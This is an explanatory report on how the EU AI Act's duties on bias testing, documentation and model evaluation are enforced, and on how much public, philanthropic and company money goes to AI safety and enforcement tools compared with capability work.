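# Trustworthy, safe and secure-by-design AI research: its funding, and the tools regulators need to enforce AI rules

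## What AI rules ask a regulator to check

Research on trustworthy, safe and secure-by-design AI covers how to build AI systems that do no unacceptable harm and withstand attack, and how to check whether a given system meets that description. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies to test certain AI systems, keep records of the tests and protect the systems against attack. A public authority can hold a company to these duties only if someone can measure whether the company has met them. Methods, programs, datasets and standards that make this measurement possible are enforcement tools. They belong to technical AI governance, the wider field of technical work that supports public decisions about AI.

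Companies, governments and foundations fund both this work and capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more or do it better. Whether enforcement tools get too small a share of the money is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what laws such as the EU's AI Act require someone to measure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke provides the full amended text, with the changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

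"Trustworthy" is the broadest term in the field's name. The European Commission states on its *AI Act* page that the aim is to foster trustworthy AI in Europe, and an expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 took the word to mean lawful, ethical and robust. "Safe" is narrower. A system is safe when the risk of harm that remains after precautions is acceptable, which is roughly the test in Article 9 of the Act. "Secure" means protected against people who mean to do damage, for instance by slipping false records into training data or crafting inputs that make a model err. A system is secure by design if this protection is part of it from the start. The nearest wording in the Act is in Article 15, which requires companies to design and develop high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The word "appropriate" recurs throughout the Act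 and causes much of the difficulty of enforcing it.

### One duty, followed as far as the fine

Software that ranks job applications, for example, is a high-risk AI system under the Act because Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. High-risk systems are those whose use lawmakers consider sensitive and subject to stricter duties. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. The "provider", the company that develops the software and puts it on the market, could try to claim this exception, but ranking candidates will nearly always count as profiling.

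Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It does not specify how to measure bias, so somebody has to choose a statistic. A common choice is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Suppose also that 400 of the men and 280 of the women were qualified, and that everyone the software selected was among them. The software then selected 75% of the qualified candidates in each group, so a measure that compares those two shares shows no disparity for the same software and applicants.

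Article 9 requires providers to test the product before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but again it gives no number. The ratio of 0.70 fails under a cut-off of 0.8, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law. Sample size matters too. If only 100 men and 100 women had applied, and 30 men and 21 women had been put forward, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the software treated the groups alike. With 1,000 in each group, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation.

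The tester also needs to know who belongs to which group. Ethnicity, religion and health are among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law mostly forbids companies to process. Article 4a of the amended Act makes an exception where processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use the exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to providers of other AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, on the ground that bias can arise there too.

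The evidence is the provider's technical documentation, which under Annex IV must contain the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a system meets the legal requirements. For hiring software, no outside body takes part in the assessment. The provider checks its own quality management and documentation, then signs a declaration.

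Outside checks begin only after a system is on sale. Each member state has market surveillance authorities for this purpose, and one of them can open an evaluation if it has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It is entitled to the full documentation and the data sets. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted checks on the data and documents or found them insufficient. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, and can take the system off its national market if the provider does not act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

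### If nobody agrees on the test

All of these later steps depend on the choice of property. Without an accepted test, the company picks the statistic, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. It must explain in its file why its metrics are appropriate, and the authority can review that explanation. But an authority that prefers a different measure must show that the company's choice was inappropriate, and in the example above both sides' calculations would be defensible. A fine based on such a disagreement would be vulnerable to challenge in court. Two national authorities could also reach opposite conclusions about the same product while both following the wording of the Act.

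Harmonised standards are supposed to prevent this. They are technical standards that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A standard on bias testing could specify which property to measure, on what sample, and perhaps what result is good enough. Standards were late, however, and the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one of their reasons for amending the Act. If the standardisation organisations fail to deliver, the Commission may issue "common specifications" with the same legal effect, but someone would still have to know what to put in them.

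Under the Act, a provider of a biometric system, such as software for recognising faces at a distance, must submit to a notified body if it has neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification to follow. A notified body is an outside organisation authorised to assess products. Oddly, providers of systems for hiring, credit scoring and education assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. The Commission can change this by secondary legislation, but in doing so it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on the work.

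### Safer systems and checkable systems

Research can make an AI system safer without making it easier to check. A training method that narrows the gap between men's and women's scores improves hiring software, but it doesn't let an inspector verify the improvement. A test the inspector can run would show whether the improvement is real, and it is just as useful when the software turns out to be bad. AI safety research, loosely defined as research meant to prevent harm from AI systems, includes both kinds of work. Sources define it differently, so a funding figure for "safety" may include a great deal of verification research or almost none. Some work serves both purposes. For example, a technique for reading a model's internal workings might help its developer repair a fault and help an inspector confirm the repair.

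Verification is distinct because it has to work for someone the developer does not employ, and against a developer with an interest in looking good. An audit is a structured check of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, by someone who reports the result. How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A method that requires white-box access is of little use to an authority that cannot get it, and a national authority examining hiring software starts from documents and data.

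### General-purpose models, and the calendar

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires their providers to write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

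Systemic risk is one of the few areas where the AI Act sets a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider can count these operations, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the duties that follow are much harder to quantify. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting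 the state of the art", which presupposes that such protocols exist. Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice or show the Commission that some other means of compliance is adequate.

The dates below are those of the amended text in Osborne Clarke.

| Who has the duty | Main things to check | Applies from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training-content summary | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models on the market before that date) | AI Office |
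| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above | AI Office |
| Providers of high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit | Risk management, data and bias, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| Providers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices | Largely the same, alongside the rules for the product | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

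The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market when they begin to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Hiring software that is on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same may therefore never have to pass the bias test. If the company that makes the hiring software also made the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, takes over supervision from the national authority, with some exceptions.

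### The Commission's powers over model providers

The AI Office began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the Office's powers as meant to escalate.

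Checks start with documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, a deadline, and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

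If the answers are insufficient, or if the aim is to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may appoint independent experts. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When choosing experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12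 months. This is full white-box access, well beyond what a national authority gets for hiring software, so evaluations of these models are more likely to be held back by the lack of a method for turning access into findings than by a lack of access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make these binding. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding of infringement.

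The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for providers with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum is €15 million for a provider with €200 million in turnover and €300 million for one with €10 billion. The same maximum applies to breaking a substantive duty, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refused information or access, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission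 can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, which is easier to show for a missing document than for an evaluation that used the wrong method.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Its rules come from states, cities, and older employment and consumer protection laws. Some are more specific than the AI Act. For example, New York City's rule on automated hiring tools specifies the impact ratio as the statistic to compute. The federal government also opposes international AI regulation on innovation grounds, as the EU's technology commissioner acknowledged in remarks reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In the United Kingdom, a 2023 government white paper left AI to existing regulators, each applying general principles within its own sector, and the government's AI Security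 Institute has tested advanced models by agreement with their developers.

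## How much money, staff and research go to safety and to capabilities

Estimates of how much AI research goes to safety range from about 2% of published papers to about 6% of one company's research computing. The estimates measure different things and use different definitions of safety, but safety is a small part of the total in each. None was designed to measure spending on enforcement tools, so they are only indirect evidence on whether regulators will get the tests they need.

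### Papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Output roughly quadrupled over the period (up 312%), but the share stayed small because the rest of AI research was growing too. Safety articles received an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

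The 2% figure is based on ETO's deliberately broad definition of safety research. ETO counts any research whose main subject is making AI systems do their job in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness against malicious inputs, explainability, bias, monitoring, and the testing and verification of deployed systems. Papers on the impact ratio of hiring software and on keeping a future superhuman system under control both qualify. The definition leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and research on public policy is less likely to qualify. A narrower definition would probably give a share below 2%.

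A classifier, rather than human readers, identified the 45,000 articles. CSET staff first labelled a sample by hand, and ETO then wrote simple rules, based mainly on keywords, for guessing whether an article belongs in the category. ETO kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they picked an article out, used them to label a larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels. The classifier then sorted every English-language AI article in the database. The 74% applies to single rules, and the finished classifier may do better or worse. Small errors matter because the category is so rare. Out of 10,000 AI articles, 2% is 200, and a classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of the ordinary articles would produce nearly 100 of those 200 by mistake. ETO treats its numbers as estimates, and they leave out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies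 keep to themselves.

ETO's newer data cover 2019 to 2024 but don't include safety's share of all AI research, so they can't be used to update the 2% figure. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author (21% of the total) and 6,772 with a Chinese author (12%), which implies a total of about 56,000. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. In the earlier analysis, the American share was 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. That is more than the newer American count, even though the newer data cover a later period and American output was rising. ETO has probably changed its data, or the way it handles articles with no recorded country, so comparisons between the two editions are risky.

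Counting papers can also understate how much safety research companies do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, although the tenth, Baidu, has only 76. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their research on their own websites, where a database of academic articles can easily miss it.

### Staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of how the leading AI companies divide their staff. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she estimated that roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) work full-time on safety. About 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI.

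Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined and so combines teams doing quite different work. The denominator is also a problem because it includes everyone the companies employ, presumably even sales staff and lawyers, who do neither safety nor capability research. If half of the 11,000 employees did no research, nearly 7% of the research staff would work on safety.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, covers the whole field rather than four companies. It estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The field probably grew by less than the totals suggest, because some of the increase comes from including more organisations that the author had found. For each organisation, the author looked at the team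 page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess.

The forum author counted 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, whereas Olson counted about 200. A few months of hiring can't explain that gap. The forum author included only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), judging partly by what they publish. Olson evidently counted a much wider set of jobs. Each number could be right for its own definition, but comparing them could make it look as if OpenAI's safety staff grew thirteenfold in a year.

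Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its staff counts were too low in some places and too high in others. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against 30 in the table. Another noticed that each update had revised the figures for earlier years upwards, and estimated that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff instead of 600. But a commenter who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that the table credits the centre with 25 people, although perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the governance of advanced AI.

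The people in this count are mostly different from those who write ETO's papers. ETO's 45,000 articles over six years average 7,500 a year, and the 600 technical staff of 2025 would each have had to finish more than twelve a year to produce that many. Most of ETO's authors must be academics working on robustness, explainability or bias, and the forum post's table of technical organisations has no category for bias. A researcher who works on tests for discrimination in hiring software would probably be counted in the 2% but not in the 1,100.

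### Inside the laboratories

Another approach is to look at what the companies publish. An informal analysis posted online in January 2026 used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. It found the safety share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to their reputations, but it missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its safety research. DeepMind's list also includes a lot of natural science research, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much of its language model work is on safety.

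A more basic problem with counting publications is that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, because competitors would use it. Publishing safety work helps competitors less, so the counts will overstate the share of work on advanced models that concerns safety, and outsiders can't estimate by how much.

Records of computing time include unpublished experiments, since those use chips too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures, including how they allocate compute (computing capacity), and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

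This is probably the best available figure for any single laboratory, but it is weak evidence. It covers one week at one company, which defined the category and did the measuring itself. A large training run that started or finished that week would have shifted the percentage. Safety research may also need fewer chips per researcher than training large models does, in which case its share of compute understates the effort. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures, which would deal with at least some of these doubts.

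### What counts as safety spending

In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring therefore makes up about a sixth of the total (20 units in every 120), nearly three times the share that Anthropic reported for safety work. The two figures probably describe different activities, so they don't show that OpenAI does more for safety. Monitoring protects the systems a company is running today, while research produces knowledge that the company or others can use later.

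There are reasonable arguments for and against counting monitoring as safety spending. Monitoring prevents harm and costs money, so leaving it out would penalise a company that protects its systems well. But if it counts, a company's safety spending rises whenever it runs more AI, even if it learns nothing new. Training methods can also be hard to classify as safety or capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust the model, came partly from safety researchers, but it also helped turn language models into products that people pay for.

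*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It defines safety research as work that builds knowledge to reduce later danger. A regulator in the model tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Extra compute for safety research can come from capability research or from customers, and taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive.

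Moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of catastrophe in Gan's baseline from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The numbers depend on how fast safety research is assumed to reduce danger. Nobody has measured that rate, so they are weak evidence of the real risk. Regardless of those assumptions, a laboratory can double its safety share without slowing capability research by taking the compute from customers.

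Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum compute shares for safety research. A legal minimum would give companies a reason to dispute what counts as safety research. A company that had to reach, say, 10% could do so by reclassifying monitoring, security or ordinary quality control as safety research, so the regulator would need a way to check the classification.

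### Government budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2025) put it at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. The budget falls by 9% and then stays flat, so inflation will reduce its value further, although the ministry's overall research budget is due to grow in real terms. According to a footnote, the sum is meant to "maintain current operations". Over the four years the institute gets £240 million, compared with £558 million for the National Measurement System, which looks after the UK's measurement standards.

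The equivalent body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and about two dozen other organisations.

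The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million (slightly above the figure in the letter) to $28.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). It would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House version of the budget would give them $725.4 million. CAISI would therefore grow while NIST, which also supplies the general measurement science that AI testing draws on, shrinks.

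Congress has not settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October under a stopgap law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. Such laws normally keep agencies at roughly the previous year's funding, so CAISI is probably still working with $10 million or $11 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

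Even the full $28 million would not all go to tests for regulators. The first purpose NIST listed for the increase was to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. CAISI would also test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and study advanced Chinese models. Much of this is security and trade policy. Some of the tests may help an authority enforce a law, but there is no federal AI statute for CAISI to support.

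### Grants

The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Although a government institute runs the fund, part of the money comes from companies whose models the research concerns. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the backers.

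The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen of those who applied. Most applicants failed at the first stage, where AISI judged relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team, so the low success rate does not by itself show that the field lacks money. The 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI did not fund are a better guide to how much more good work the fund could have supported, though they too may have failed on merit.

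Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is one of the main private foundations supporting the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Another funder is the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so company money is involved here too.

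Philanthropic funding is hard to total because a commitment may cover several years, and the same dollar can be counted twice, once in a foundation's giving and again in the income of the group that receives it. Some pledges also combine safety with other purposes. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment covering both health research and "AI resilience". If all of that were counted as safety funding, it would far exceed every other figure in the field.

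### What capabilities cost

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's filing for a planned stock-market listing reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

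Neither figure is a budget for capability research, because both companies use a good part of their compute to answer customers' requests and the compute bills leave out researchers' pay. Anthropic's revenue of $16.286 billion for the same six months gives some idea of the volume of requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but this is promised future spending and isn't comparable with one year's safety grants.

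Investment in data centres is larger still. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output. Most of the capacity serves purposes other than the race for better language models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other chips are used to select advertisements, rank posts on social networks or serve smaller companies. Adding the $1 trillion to the laboratories' own spending would count some of the money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from the cloud companies that build the data centres.

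### One comparison, worked through

Four of the sums above serve as a sample of public and charitable money for safety: AISI's £60 million for 2026/27, the Alignment Project's £27 million, CAISI's $10 million and FAR.AI's $30 million. They total $153 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. This total is inflated because it treats multi-year grants as one year's money and may count some of AISI's spending twice, but it also leaves out universities, most foundations and everything the companies do themselves. The table below compares it with the other measures.

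| Counted as safety | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's 6% of Anthropic's research compute | The other 94% | 16 to 1 |
| Olson's 373 staff | The other 10,600 or so | 28 to 1 |
| ETO's 2% of AI articles | The other 98% | 49 to 1 |
| Sample of $153 million | Half of OpenAI's 2026 compute, if half is for research | 160 to 1 |
| Sample of $153 million | All of OpenAI's 2026 compute, $50 billion | 330 to 1 |
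| CAISI's $10 million | All of OpenAI's 2026 compute, $50 billion | 5,000 to 1 |
| Sample of $153 million | World AI capital spending, about $1 trillion | 6,500 to 1 |

The gap looks modest in the first row and very large in the last, though the arithmetic is correct in both. The rows suit different questions. The first is relevant to how a laboratory sets its priorities, and the comparisons with OpenAI's compute are relevant to whether public bodies can afford to keep up with the companies they study. The last row is of little use, because it includes chips that rank advertisements, and an alignment researcher's grant would not otherwise be spent on those.

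Including company money also changes the estimate of safety spending more than any other choice. If all of Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 had gone to research, and safety's share had been 6% throughout, as in July, safety work would have used about $540 million of it, which is an upper limit. If research took half of the compute, the figure would be around $270 million, still well above the whole sample for a year. The laboratories may therefore be the largest safety funders, but the usual comparison of charitable grants with corporate spending leaves out what they spend on safety.

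None of these ratios shows how much safety work would be enough. Checking a system should cost much less than building it, and an inspector can reuse a good test on hundreds of products. A ratio of 330 to 1 would be alarming if every new model needed its own expensive evaluation method, but perhaps tolerable if a few well-made tests covered most of the law's requirements.

### The part that goes to enforcement tools

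None of these counts shows how much safety money goes to enforcement tools. ETO includes testing and verification in its definition but doesn't report them separately. AISI and CAISI each appear as a single figure in their government's plans. FAR.AI is using its new money for four purposes, including a technical governance team that will develop ways to verify developers' safety claims, but it doesn't say how much goes to each.

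The nearest thing to a staffing record is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which sorts technical organisations by category. Three are listed under "evals", the testing of models for dangerous abilities or behaviour: AISI with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Those 100 people are about a sixth of the 600 or so technical staff. Five "AI security" groups have another 21 people. The table of non-technical organisations includes AI Standards Labs, with two people.

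Evaluation gets from a sixth to more than half of the resources, depending on whether they are measured by staff or money. AISI and CAISI account for $88 million of the $153 million in the sample, and testing models is central to the work of both. The upper figure is certainly too high for enforcement tools, because AISI also funds research on making models safer, and because testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack answers only some of the questions that arise under a law.

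Such tests are useful for the evaluations that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires, but they give almost no help to a national authority that has to decide whether hiring software discriminates. University departments do most of the research on that question, and it falls within ETO's 2%. An ordinary grant description will rarely show whether the research will produce a method an inspector could use or a way of making one product fairer. Funders could find out by asking applicants whether someone outside the company could run the method and what access to the system that person would need.

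## Why this work may attract too little money

Work on enforcement tools is underfunded if one more euro spent on it would do more good for society than the same euro spent elsewhere. The average return on past spending doesn't show whether this is true. The gap between spending on safety and spending on capabilities also doesn't show by itself that safety gets too little, because funders may already have paid for every worthwhile project in a small field and still be turning down good projects in a large one.

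### Measuring the value of the next dollar

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this test to the risk that AI causes human extinction. In the model, society should move money from consumption to risk reduction until the benefit of the last dollar moved equals the value of the consumption given up. Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million against $56,000). A rough calculation multiplies these values (0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018) and would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP. The full model gives 15.8% under its central assumptions.

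That answer is sensitive to its assumptions. The central ones are that money could remove half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On those assumptions, the first dollar buys roughly $4 worth of safety. But if the risk is 0.5% and a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the removable part, the first dollar buys about 90 cents' worth, and the best budget is zero. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, reports that the best budget was zero in about a third of 10 million simulations, although the average was slightly above 8% of GDP.

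Attitudes to risk matter too. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a planner who must accept some chance of immediate extinction in return for much faster growth. With growth of 30% a year and future welfare discounted at 3%, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with moderately high risk aversion would accept a chance of up to 0.28%, and one with moderately low risk aversion a chance of up to 45%. (The text gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

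Neither model covers tests for hiring software. A similar calculation for those tests would require knowing how many unlawful products a test would catch and how much harm each would otherwise do. Without such numbers, the argument that this work is underfunded rests on reasons to think that the people who decide on spending ignore part of the benefit. These reasons can show that spending is likely too low, but not by how much.

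### Tests that anyone can use

Suppose a reliable bias test costs €2 million to develop and would save each of 100 software companies €50,000 in legal uncertainty. The total benefit is €5 million, but a company that paid for the whole test itself would lose €1.95 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call such a test a public good because one company's use leaves no less for the others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. The developer could keep the method secret and sell licences, but a secret method is a poor basis for a fine, because the accused company must be able to contest the result. Governments also have a reason to wait, since a regulator in one country can use a test that another country paid for.

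The funding of existing assessors fits this account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that organisations that assess AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from the leading AI companies. That list doesn't include the users of AI systems. They may have no way to pay for independent assessments jointly, or they may not value them much, and the funding pattern is consistent with either explanation.

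Public goods are usually funded with public money, and universities are the obvious recipients. Academic careers, however, depend on publishing new methods. A bias test needs someone to update it when the law changes, when it is adapted to another language, or when companies learn to pass it without improving their products, and these updates seldom make good papers. The higher citation counts of safety articles in ETO's data suggest that academics don't suffer for choosing safety as a topic, but they are little guide to how maintenance is rewarded, because citations go to the first paper. More research grants on the usual terms would therefore not solve this problem. Permanent posts for engineers would help more, as would a public institute that maintains tests as Britain's National Measurement System maintains physical standards.

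### Harm to people outside the sale

When a vendor sells biased hiring software to an employer, applicants lose the most, but they are not party to the sale. The vendor has little financial reason to pay for protecting them unless it risks legal penalties or damage to its reputation.

A company that ignores its users' losses may spend much less on security than one that counts them. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more on protection than about 37% of the loss it expects without it. Each additional euro spent on protection tends to remove less risk than the one before. Suppose a company expects breaches to cost it €1 million and its users €9 million. It will spend at most €370,000 if it counts only its own loss, but the limit rises to €3.7 million if it has to count its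 users' losses too. The best amount is often far below these limits, so more security spending is not always better.

Liability would make the company count the other €9 million. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that regulators should hold developers of the most advanced models legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. Discrimination by hiring software is hard to prove, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and proof requires data on many applicants and a test that a court will accept. Liability is also a weak deterrent to the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

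Buyers cannot easily judge how safe an AI product is. An employer comparing two hiring products can check their price and speed, but cannot tell which discriminates less without a test it trusts. Without such a test, a vendor that has paid to reduce bias cannot charge more for the better product, so it has less reason to pay for that work again.

Even specialists have trouble seeing what companies do. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using the judgements of seven outside reviewers. Four of the nine didn't return the institute's 35-question survey. The institute could not assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it had to assume that their official reports were true. An ordinary buyer will hardly do better. A certificate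 from a trusted tester would help, and large buyers such as governments could insist on one.

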